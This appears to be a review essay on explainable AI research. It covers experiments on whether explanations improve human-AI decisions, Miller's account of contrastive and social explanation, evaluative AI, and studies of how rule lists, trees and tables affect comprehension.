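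Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the advice. If so, explanations may matter less than what the person already knows.

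In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers with 1,955 effects. This time, people gained more from working with an AI when it explained itself. The result offers only limited support for readable models, because the analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and a larger gain over working alone could just mean that people followed a better AI more often.

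Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested rules on a task close to the bank example. They divided 288 people, most with little experience of lending, into six groups. One group had no AI, and another saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus a different type of explanation for each group: an if-then rule, a chart of feature weights, three similar applications, or three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's answer. Each person decided on eight loan applications, and the AI was wrong about three of them.

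No type of explanation raised accuracy enough to pass the threshold Cau and Spano had set in advance. The altered applications came closest, although participants found them harder to understand than the feature weights. Participants using the AI agreed with its wrong answers between 72% and 85% of the time, depending on the application. Some would probably have made the same mistake unaided, so not all of this agreement was misplaced trust. The experiment also does not test Rudin's proposal, because the AI was a random forest and a separate method produced the rules afterwards. A rule list that makes the decision itself might do better, though the rule shown on screen for an applicant would look much the same.

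### Were these fair tests?

Most participants in these experiments are laypeople, and loan officers or doctors might use explanations better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results could differ with domain experts or with other models, such as rule lists. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. Neither finding shows how much experts gain from explanations in particular. The more realistic of the two studies with fraud analysts tested this and found no added benefit from three popular explanation methods, but it covers only one job.

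Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the Bansal experiments, give a different reason for the disappointing results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer, which is not easy in most tasks. If an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. The bank's rule list shows why the bank refused an applicant but not whether she would have repaid the loan, so a loan officer can follow every rule and still be no better at spotting a wrong refusal.

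This fits the apartment and loan experiments well, since participants could not work out the right answer from any coefficient or rule. It fits the meal experiment less well. People could compare either explanation with the photograph, yet they caught more mistakes with one than with the other. How much effort checking takes seems to matter, as well as whether checking is possible.

If Fok and Weld are right, better explanations will not help much with decisions of this kind. They could still help a customer contest a refusal, or an engineer find a bad rule before anyone uses the model. Those uses are closer to the argument from incompleteness. None of these experiments asked participants to inspect a whole model for faults.

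### Which links have support?

The best-supported link is between a model's size and how well people can simulate it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations needed to work out a model's output for one input. In a test with 1,000 people, participants predicted a model's output and answered what-if questions about it less accurately when the model needed more operations. In the apartment experiments, people also simulated the clear model much better with two features than with eight. The evidence for faithfulness as a proxy is weaker, because Baer and colleagues found that only some improvements in faithfulness helped people predict an AI's answers.

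Ratings are a poor substitute for testing what people can do, as the preferences in the meal experiment showed. Combining several tests into one score is also risky. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) asked 271 people to predict a group restaurant recommender's suggestions, change them and spot wrong ones. They advise researchers to analyse these tasks separately. Text and charts explaining the recommendations improved neither people's perceived understanding of the system nor their performance on the tasks, but the system's method of combining the group's ratings affected both. This modestly supports choosing an understandable procedure over explaining a confusing one.

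The evidence is weakest that people who can simulate a model, meaning predict its output, make better decisions with it. In the apartment experiments, people who could simulate the model better did not make better use of it. In the meal experiment, simulation scores did not reflect a difference of 15 percentage points in how often people overcame the AI's mistakes. Two tasks with laypeople do not prove that every simplified test fails. Asking volunteers to find a model's mistakes would resemble a loan officer's review more closely than asking them to predict its output, but researchers would still have to compare the results with those of real reviews.

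For some jobs, though, simulating the model is the real task. A nurse who adds up a sleep apnoea score by hand has to get the same total as the model, so the hospital can learn what it needs to know by testing whether she does.

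## What do people expect from an explanation?

Computer scientists designed most of the explanations in those experiments, from the apartment formula to the charts of feature weights. Miller had objected to this in 2017, arguing that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson. Miller and two colleagues, who called this "the inmates running the asylum", found in a small sample of papers that researchers typically did not cite or build on social science.

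Like Miller, Doshi-Velez and Kim distrusted intuition, but they proposed testing new explanations in experiments. Miller wanted researchers to start with what was already known about how people explain things to each other, so he surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

The review separates three easily confused parts of explaining an event: finding its causes, selecting a few of them, and conveying those few to a particular person. Miller complains that most work on explainable AI stops after finding causes, which is often the easiest part for a program because the causes of its decisions are all on record. There are usually far too many causes to pass on. One psychologist drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and it contained over 20 events and 30 causes. The philosopher Hanson imagined four explanations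 of a death on the road, all of which could be right: a doctor would cite haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the corner.

### Why this and not that?

The first of Miller's four main findings is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of some other outcome they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about the mythos of interpretability) proposed that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart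 in the history of not-Q.

Miller illustrates the idea with an imaginary program that uses a simplified table to sort pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

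In Miller's example, a program labels a picture "spider", and the user asks why it didn't choose "beetle". The program mentions only the legs, although the table lists four differences: a spider has eight legs instead of six, eight eyes instead of two, no compound eyes, and no wings instead of two. Comparing the spider with a beetle rules out only the stinger as an explanation, since neither animal has one.

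Any one of the four differences rules out a beetle, so the listener needs only one, and the best choice depends on what she already knows and can check. Suppose she knows that beetles have six legs, but not how many eyes they have or what a compound eye is. She has already noticed that no wings are visible, and assumes that the beetle has folded them away. The number of legs is then the only difference that is both new to her and easy for her to check. A different answer might be better for an expert on insect eyes.

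In this table, a fly differs from a beetle only in its eyes, so "why a fly and not a beetle?" has only one possible answer. Without the beetle as a foil, the question is harder to answer because no single feature separates a fly from all three other animals. The program would have to cite at least two, such as five eyes and two wings. This illustrates Peter Lipton's claim that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones.

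Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested the idea on a classification task. They asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The people describing the robots mentioned more features, while those explaining concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another. This supports the theory for cases where people can see the alternatives. It is more doubtful that every "why" question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that some people ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. They also point out that a contrast can be between two properties, two objects or two times.

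### What a rule list leaves for the reader to work out

A rule list states conditions but no foil. At a bank the foil is easy to supply, since anyone who is refused presumably wants to know why they didn't get a loan. Even then, the line that decides a case may not explain the refusal. Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, an income of 20,000 and savings of 4,000, and is refused under line 4, which reads "otherwise, refuse". The explanation is in two earlier lines, which did not apply because her income is below 30,000 and her savings are below 10,000. Raising either one enough would have got her the loan.

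The opposite problem arises for the applicant with savings of 15,000, who got a loan under line 3. He reached that line partly because his income was too low for line 2, so a printout of his path through the list would include his low income, even though it did not help him get the loan. An explanation that compares his case with a refusal would leave out his low income and include only his savings and payment record.

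Applicants may also have foils that the bank didn't expect. The woman with savings of 4,000 might ask why her brother got a loan when he earns the same and has also never missed a payment. If he has savings of 12,000, the answer is the difference in their savings. If she asks why the bank accepted her last year, when she earned 31,000, the answer is her income. The same list can therefore give two true explanations of the same refusal, depending on which comparison she makes.

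Miller suggests that even readable models such as decision trees could have a second model alongside them, used only for explanation. Rudin would presumably object, since an interpretable model is supposed to provide its own explanation. For a list this short, the disagreement matters little, because a simple program could take the applicant's foil and work out the relevant differences from the list itself, without a second model that might disagree with it. It is harder to identify the foil when people ask only "why?". Miller then falls back on comparing the case with a normal one. A patient diagnosed with glaucoma, for example, could see how she differs from typical people who don't have it.

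### Which causes do people choose?

The second finding is that people select causes, and do so with fairly regular biases. One of the strongest is towards whatever was abnormal. Kahneman and Tversky told people about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car on the way home. In one version he had taken an unusual route to enjoy the view, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only", and were more likely to undo the unusual route or the early departure, whichever they had read about. When asked to imagine themselves as relatives of the truck's teenage driver, who was on drugs, people more often undid something the teenager had done, so they were not simply choosing the least probable event in the story.

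Hilton and Slugoski built a theory on people's preference for explanations that cite abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody would offer oxygen as the explanation, because it is present at every launch. Faulty seals are a better explanation because most shuttles don't have them.

"Abnormal" can also mean "against the rules". Samland and Waldmann described an office where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, and then there are none left. Participants gave the professor's action a causal rating more than three times as high as the assistant's, although both had done the same thing. They seem to have understood "cause" partly as "who is to blame". Staff at the bank might similarly mention missed payments before a low income, even when both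 counted equally in the decision, because missed payments look more like the applicant's own fault.

People also favour explanations that cite intentional actions. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied how the water had got there. Participants thought the explanation was best when someone had sprayed the road deliberately, worse when someone had spilled water by accident, and worst when the water came from a storm.

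The psychologist Malle has the most developed theory of how people explain behaviour. In this theory, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes and intentional behaviour mainly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires that led the person to act. We ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but not for their reasons for falling over. People can also explain an intentional action by the background to its reasons, such as culture or personality, or by whatever made the action possible. O'Laughlin and Malle asked participants why several people had all come to the same department store. Participants tended to give background, such as a sale that day, if the shoppers were strangers, and a desire, such as spending the day together, if they were friends.

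Miller expects people to want reasons from machines as well. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Reasons suit a robot that plans its actions to reach a goal better than they suit a loan classifier. The bank's list has no desires, and "we want to avoid losses" is the managers' reason for using it. The condition about savings is a cause of the refusal, and an applicant who hears only about losses doesn't learn what in her own case led to it.

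One experiment in the review counts against keeping explanations as short as possible. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether what they included was correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate understanding of the recommender, though people found them demanding to use. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. So even if people normally offer each other one or two causes, those may not be enough to understand a piece of software.

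### Is the likeliest explanation the best one?

One of the two claims under Miller's third finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is that a statistical pattern does not satisfy people as an explanation unless they also learn what causes the pattern. Josephson and Josephson imagine drawing a ball from a bag of red balls. "Someone painted it" explains why this ball is red, but "All the balls in the bag are red" does not. The second statement does, however, explain why a red ball came out of the bag.

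The same distinction applies to classifiers. When the user of the arthropod program asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". This is a statistical pattern, but it also caused the program to learn the rule. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A rule about income answers the first question, but to answer the second, the bank would have to know why people with low incomes fail to repay, and its data may not contain that.

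The other claim is that people do not always prefer the explanation most likely to be true. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to a combination of three: stopping exercise, glandular fever and a stomach virus. Lombrozo noticed that this preference could be good reasoning about probability, because one event is more likely than three together if all of them are equally common.

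Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment and told some participants how common each disease was, choosing numbers that made the combination more likely than the single disease. People still favoured the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The preference weakened further when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the diseases occurring together, so that they did not have to calculate it.

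These results show a bias towards simplicity, and the conjunction fallacy shows one towards plausible detail. But the results also show that people respond to probabilities, so the heading is too strong. The experiments also bear only on the second claim. Miller supports the claim that statistics leave people unsatisfied mainly with examples like the red balls.

### Explanation as conversation

The fourth finding is that explanations are social. Hilton observes that "explain" is a verb for three parties: someone explains something to someone. An explanation should therefore follow the ordinary rules of conversation, which the philosopher Grice set out as four groups of maxims:

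- quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for
- quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more
- relation: be relevant
- manner: be clear, brief and orderly

The maxims apply to charts and pictures as much as to words. For explanation, they mainly imply that the speaker should leave out causes the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people do this. Participants read a police report about George, whom police had charged with assault after a fight at school, and then explained the assault to a listener who was secretly a researcher. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George, some that the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some that the listener knew about neither. Participants adapted their explanations to these beliefs, picking out something abnormal that they thought the listener hadn't heard.

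Listeners expect speakers to mention only facts that matter. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme, with higher grades for the David who studied 3 hours and lower grades for the one who studied 31. In a later study, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts had been picked at random, and the effect disappeared, apparently because these participants no longer assumed the facts were relevant.

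This is a practical reason not to print an applicant's whole path through a rule list. If the bank gives the man with savings of 15,000 the explanation "income below 30,000, savings of at least 10,000" for his loan approval, he may reasonably conclude that his low income helped.

People also ask follow-up questions. After hearing about the eight legs, the user in Miller's example asks how the program counted them, and it highlights them in the picture. She then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and finally why it didn't answer "octopus". It replies that it classifies only arthropods. A rule list about legs and wings could answer only her original question. The follow-up questions concern how the program reads a picture, what it learned from and what it is for, so its developers would have to provide that information separately.

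Cawsey's EDGE, a system from the early 1990s that explained complex principles in dialogue, tracked what its user seemed to know and adjusted what it said. Its evaluation was anecdotal and involved only a few people. The philosopher Walton worked on a related problem, how an explainer can tell when to stop. Walton proposed testing the listener with new questions, since someone can repeat an explanation without understanding it. Forward and counterfactual simulation tests check understanding in much the same way.

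### Scientists and auditors

Miller limits the account to everyday explanations, which concern why a particular thing happened. His reason is that users lose trust in a system when they can't understand particular decisions, and are not trying to build general theories. This describes a loan applicant well, but it leaves out two groups with a strong interest in readable models.

Scientists want the general relationship. Overton's model of scientific explanation, which Miller includes in the review, has several levels, from theories down to data. In this model, an explanation that connects two levels must mention every level in between, which is nearly the opposite of selecting one or two causes. Explaining can also make exceptions harder to notice. Williams and colleagues had people learn to sort examples into categories and asked some of them to explain the categories as they learned. Those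 people did better than the others on cases that fitted the pattern and worse on exceptions.

An auditor is often looking for those exceptions and also needs to know that nothing is missing, so the six largest terms of the hospital readmissions model would not be enough. Martens and colleagues note that auditors and regulators may need rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that ordinary users want.

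Comparing contrasting cases suits auditing and science better than giving only a few selected causes does. An auditor can ask why the bank accepted a man but refused a woman with the same income, savings and payment record, and a scientist can ask why a treated group recovered but an untreated group didn't. But they need to choose the comparisons themselves and see every difference between the cases.

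### Convincing and false

A deeper problem is that Miller's evidence is mostly about which explanations people give and prefer. The meal experiment showed that people can prefer an explanation even when they make more mistakes with it. Miller acknowledges this tension and allows that "a less likely explanation that is more convincing" may be better if the aim is to win someone's trust so that they act in some beneficial way. A bank could use the same argument to justify giving customers explanations that discourage them from complaining.

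Martens and colleagues use invented examples to show how this could go wrong. In the simplest one, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of "employment stability", a feature its model doesn't use. The explanation fits what most people believe about lending, so she has little reason to doubt it. Similarly, a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already thinks, even though the model works differently. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. Both of these explanations would meet that definition, so Martens and colleagues also require faithfulness.

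Faithfulness does not remove the danger either. In another example, the bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. This is true of the bank's model, but she would also have got the loan if she were a man, which the bank deliberately leaves out. Grice's maxims require speakers to avoid false statements but also to be selective, and the bank exploits listeners' assumption that a speaker has selected what matters.

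These examples show that this can happen, but not how often. They suggest one advantage of a published rule list over a well-made explanation of a single decision. If the list had a rule that mentions sex, anyone could read it, whatever the bank chose to tell this applicant.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, drew the more radical conclusion that tools that help people make decisions often shouldn't recommend anything. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This survey too measured preference, which is little evidence of which friend would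 improve their decisions.

Miller argues that current explanations make software behave like Bluster. Even contrastive explanations, which the earlier review recommended, usually present only what supports the machine's answer and what counts against the alternatives. Miller proposes replacing them with "evaluative AI", which lets the user choose a hypothesis and shows the evidence for and against it. In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma then sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

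Research on how experts make decisions shows that they tend to think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller applies the same criticism to Rudin's proposal. An interpretable model shows how it reached its own answer, but a user who is considering another answer has to work out the case for it without help. A loan officer who wants to lend to the woman with savings of 4,000 would learn from the rule list why her application fails, but not how much her clean payment record counts in her favour. This is a fair criticism of interpretable models as decision support. It does not affect their use for finding faults,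 and Miller accepts that explainable AI has uses beyond decision support.

The first controlled trial came from Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 laypeople to judge whether the prices of twelve houses were low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about six of the twelve. Its evidence came from a formula that compares how common a feature is under a hypothesis with how common it is otherwise:

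weight of evidence = log [P(feature | hypothesis) ÷ P(feature | any other hypothesis)].

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio of these percentages is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so being new is evidence that a house is high-priced. If the percentages were reversed, the logarithm would be negative and being new would be evidence against a high price.

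One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a recommendation.

| Result | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
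| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The third group scored significantly better than the other two, but the difference was small. Someone who gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

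The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The third group agreed with wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often than the first group, but rejected right answers about 7 points more often. If those rates stayed the same, the two effects would cancel out for an AI that was right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the recommendation would probably lead to better decisions. People might behave differently, though, with an AI that was seldom wrong.

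The trial did not fully test Prudence's method either, because participants could look for the price with the most support without first forming their own idea, and that often revealed what the AI would have recommended. Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices in writing. People who saw the evidence on all three prices used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house whose correct price was "high", the evidence pointed firmly to "medium", and everyone in that group followed it.

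Miller expected the method to demand more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of clinical AI, makes the same prediction. In the house-price trial, though, all three groups took about 18 minutes. Later work has developed the method further. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turns the skin-lesion idea into working software. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues propose basing such tools on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing arguments and the objections to them.

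Later experiments test parts of the idea. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's help. Those who could open the source documents judged the AI's output successfully whatever kind of explanation they got, and about two-thirds of them opened every document. Participants also saw the AI's verdict, so the result supports supplying evidence but not withholding recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares recommendations with hypothesis-driven help among 290 people deciding whether a theme was present in a text. It measures their ability to tell the cases apart separately from their tendency to answer "yes", because a simple accuracy score may not reveal a change in that tendency.

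The least encouraging result comes from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which studied trained professionals' decisions in medical emergencies where every minute counts. They made better decisions with an AI summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no AI, but the summary alone made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. The researchers suspect that a conflicting recommendation makes people reconsider, whereas a summary lets them look for whatever supports their first idea. However, they tested only one kind of summary, which did not set out evidence for and against each diagnosis. Miller also intended the method for decisions where there is time to explore the options.

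## Are shorter rules easier to use?

Most rule-learning programs favour short models. CORELS, for instance, adds a penalty for every rule on its list. One reason is that a long list is more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so a shorter one often predicts new cases better. The other is a belief that people understand short models more easily. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) quotes Pazzani, who complained in 2000 that no study had shown this.

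Testing the belief requires a decision about what "understand" means. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate three properties of a model:

- Comprehensibility: one model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- Justifiability: one model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge.
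- Plausibility: roughly, how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation for a prediction.

Whether people can use a short rule is a separate question from whether they believe it. Anyone can apply a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but it contradicts what people know about weather. A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and fits experience, yet few people would find it a satisfying explanation. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project was comprehensible but not justifiable, since a doctor could have applied it correctly and would still have rejected it.

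In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed testing whether people can use what a program has learned. His most demanding standard for the field required a program to teach people what it had learned, so that they performed better than they would after studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues published experiments of this kind in 2018. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the experiments tested whether people could apply a learned concept to new problems, how long they spent inspecting it, and whether they could give it a meaningful name.

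### Tables, trees and rule sets

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) was an early comparison of formats. Business students who had never used decision tables, trees or rules worked with all three in a credit-scoring task. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' speed, accuracy and confidence.

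Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016) that the tables did best. A decision table pairs combinations of conditions with outcomes. In the successful version, each case matched exactly one entry, so a reader could find that entry and ignore the rest. The bank's table would need one row for applicants with two or more missed payments and three for everyone else, covering those with enough income, those with too little income but enough savings, and those with too little of both.

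Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared rule sets with rule lists in 2016. Their program looks for accurate rule sets with few rules, few conditions and little overlap, so that two rules seldom apply to the same case. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately with these rule sets than with rule lists. One possible reason is that nobody can describe what line 3 of the bank's list does without also reading lines 1 and 2. But Lage and colleagues object that comparisons like this rarely identify which property of the better format made the difference. Here it could have been the lack of order, the length of the rules or the small overlap.

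Piltaver and colleagues used only decision trees and varied their structure. Their 98-question survey had 69 respondents, including experts and novices in data mining. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, and each question in a tree had two to four possible answers. Respondents used the trees for four kinds of task, including classifying cases, while the researchers recorded how long each answer took and whether it was correct.

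The most important influence was what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, which earlier researchers had usually overlooked. It is how far down the tree a person has to go to answer the question at hand. In the bank's tree, it takes one step to find out what happens to an applicant with three missed payments, and three steps for an applicant with a clean record and a low income. Adding branches at the bottom of the tree would not make the first question any harder.

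This supports Lipton's suggestion that a model's overall size differs from the work needed for a single prediction. It also suggests a better proxy measure than the number of rules. Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted sum of leaf depths. Suppose the bank weights each leaf by its share of applicants. If 20% have too many missed payments (one step), 50% have enough income (two steps) and the other 30% need all three steps, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.1 steps. A much larger tree could have a lower average if most of its applicants reached a leaf near the top. But the trees in the survey had at most 11 leaves, so the results give little idea of how people would cope with a tree of 50.

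### Feeding aliens

Lage and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, ran the most systematic experiments on rule sets to find out which kind of complexity hinders readers most. The rules described fictional aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one version, a machine had supposedly learned which foods each alien liked in various settings, and in the other, which medicines suited each alien's symptoms. A typical rule was that if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains, and every question concerned a new alien.

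The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one property at a time. Participants did three tasks with them:

- Simulation: choose a food or medicine that would satisfy the alien.
- Verification: decide whether a suggested food or medicine would satisfy it.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the alien's satisfaction with the suggestion would change if one fact about it were different.

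Each of the three experiments had a food version and a medicine version. The first varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each outcome (2 or 5). The second varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which here means combinations of conditions that recur throughout the rules. Some rule sets defined each chunk once under a name, like "reliable payer" in the bank's rules, and then used the name, while others wrote the chunk out in full wherever it occurred. The third experiment varied how many times each condition appeared (from 2 to 5).

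Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each version of each experiment, but analysed the answers of only 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing the practice questions. Many of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard, so the results describe readers who could already use a rule set reasonably well.

The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds.

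| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more chunk | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | +13.0 | +7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The number of chunks and the use of names had statistically significant effects in both versions, while repeated conditions had no significant effect in either. Extra lines and extra terms had significant effects only for medicines according to the paper's table of results, but only for foods according to its text. The estimates are similar in both versions, so this discrepancy matters little.

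An extra chunk therefore slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. This is partly because Lage and colleagues designed the experiments so that every chunk was needed to reach the answer, whereas readers could scan the lines for the conditions that described the alien and skip the rest. As in Piltaver and colleagues' study of trees, the difficulty came mainly from the parts of the model that readers had to work through. Slack and colleagues similarly found that people simulate a model less accurately when it requires more operations.

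Because repeated conditions had a small effect, Lage and colleagues suggest that people who write learning algorithms should pay more attention to length and to how a model introduces new concepts. Lakkaraju and colleagues' program, for example, avoids overlap between rules, which Lage and colleagues treat as much the same thing as avoiding repeated conditions.

### Why did names slow people down?

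People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules used named chunks than when the chunks were written out in full. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, because defining a thing once and reusing it, as programmers do, makes each line shorter. They suggest that readers can find the answer on one long line when a chunk is written out, but have to look at another line and come back when it is named. Named chunks may also make it harder to scan the rules for the facts about the alien.

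Names had little chance to be useful in this experiment, because each question concerned a new alien and participants had no reason to remember a definition once they had answered. A loan officer who applied the term "reliable payer" fifty times a day would soon stop looking up its definition, and might already know the concept. Schmid, Muggleton and colleagues found in 2016 that intermediate concepts which people recognised could sometimes make a learned program faster to simulate. Together, the two results suggest that an unfamiliar term slows readers at first, but may save them time later if they already know the concept or use the term often. The alien experiments could not test the effect of frequent use, because no participant used a term often enough.

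### Slower but no less accurate

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility only by the mistakes people make, so under their definition this is no evidence that shorter rule sets are more comprehensible. The experiments show only that people take longer to use some rule sets than others.

Lage and colleagues think their instructions explain this. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people who found a rule set difficult spent longer on it. In pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when they set a time limit or asked people to answer quickly. People also rated the rule sets that took longer as harder to use. These ratings may partly reflect pay, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

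People did make more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation, and they generally took longest to answer them. Lage and colleagues suspect that people first simulate the original case and then do more work for the altered one. Someone refused a loan who asks what would have changed the decision is asking a counterfactual question, and a list of rules that staff can apply quickly may still be awkward to use for answering it.

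### When the reader has to hurry

*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 186 people, nearly all without military experience, played the role of a soldier at a checkpoint. They had limited time to decide whether each approaching simulated vehicle was civilian or a suicide attacker. A vehicle reached the checkpoint in about 17 seconds, or 28 if it slowed down.

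One group learned what the researchers call a fast-and-frugal tree, a tree that can give an answer after every question. As a rule list, it reads:

1. If the vehicle has more than one occupant, treat it as civilian.
2. Otherwise, if it does not slow down or stop, treat it as hostile.
3. Otherwise, if there are other signs of a threat, treat it as hostile.
4. Otherwise, treat it as civilian.

A second group learned a complete tree, which requires answering all three questions every time and has eight leaves. A third learned a table that gives a percentage risk for each of the eight combinations of answers, with an instruction to shoot if the risk is above 50%. All three models make the same decision about every vehicle, so any difference between the groups had to come from the format.

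Participants studied their model for three minutes, then practised with feedback until they had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row. About 15 minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce the model from memory.

| Result | Short tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of vehicles before mastery (minimum 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
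| Average share of mistakes | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Average score for reproducing the model | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| People who reproduced it perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

Here people made fewer mistakes with the shorter model, which makes it more comprehensible by the strict definition. The differences in mistakes and learning speed were modest, and everyone eventually mastered their model, but the differences in memory were larger. People who were weak at statistics remembered the short tree about as well as others did, which was not true of the other two formats.

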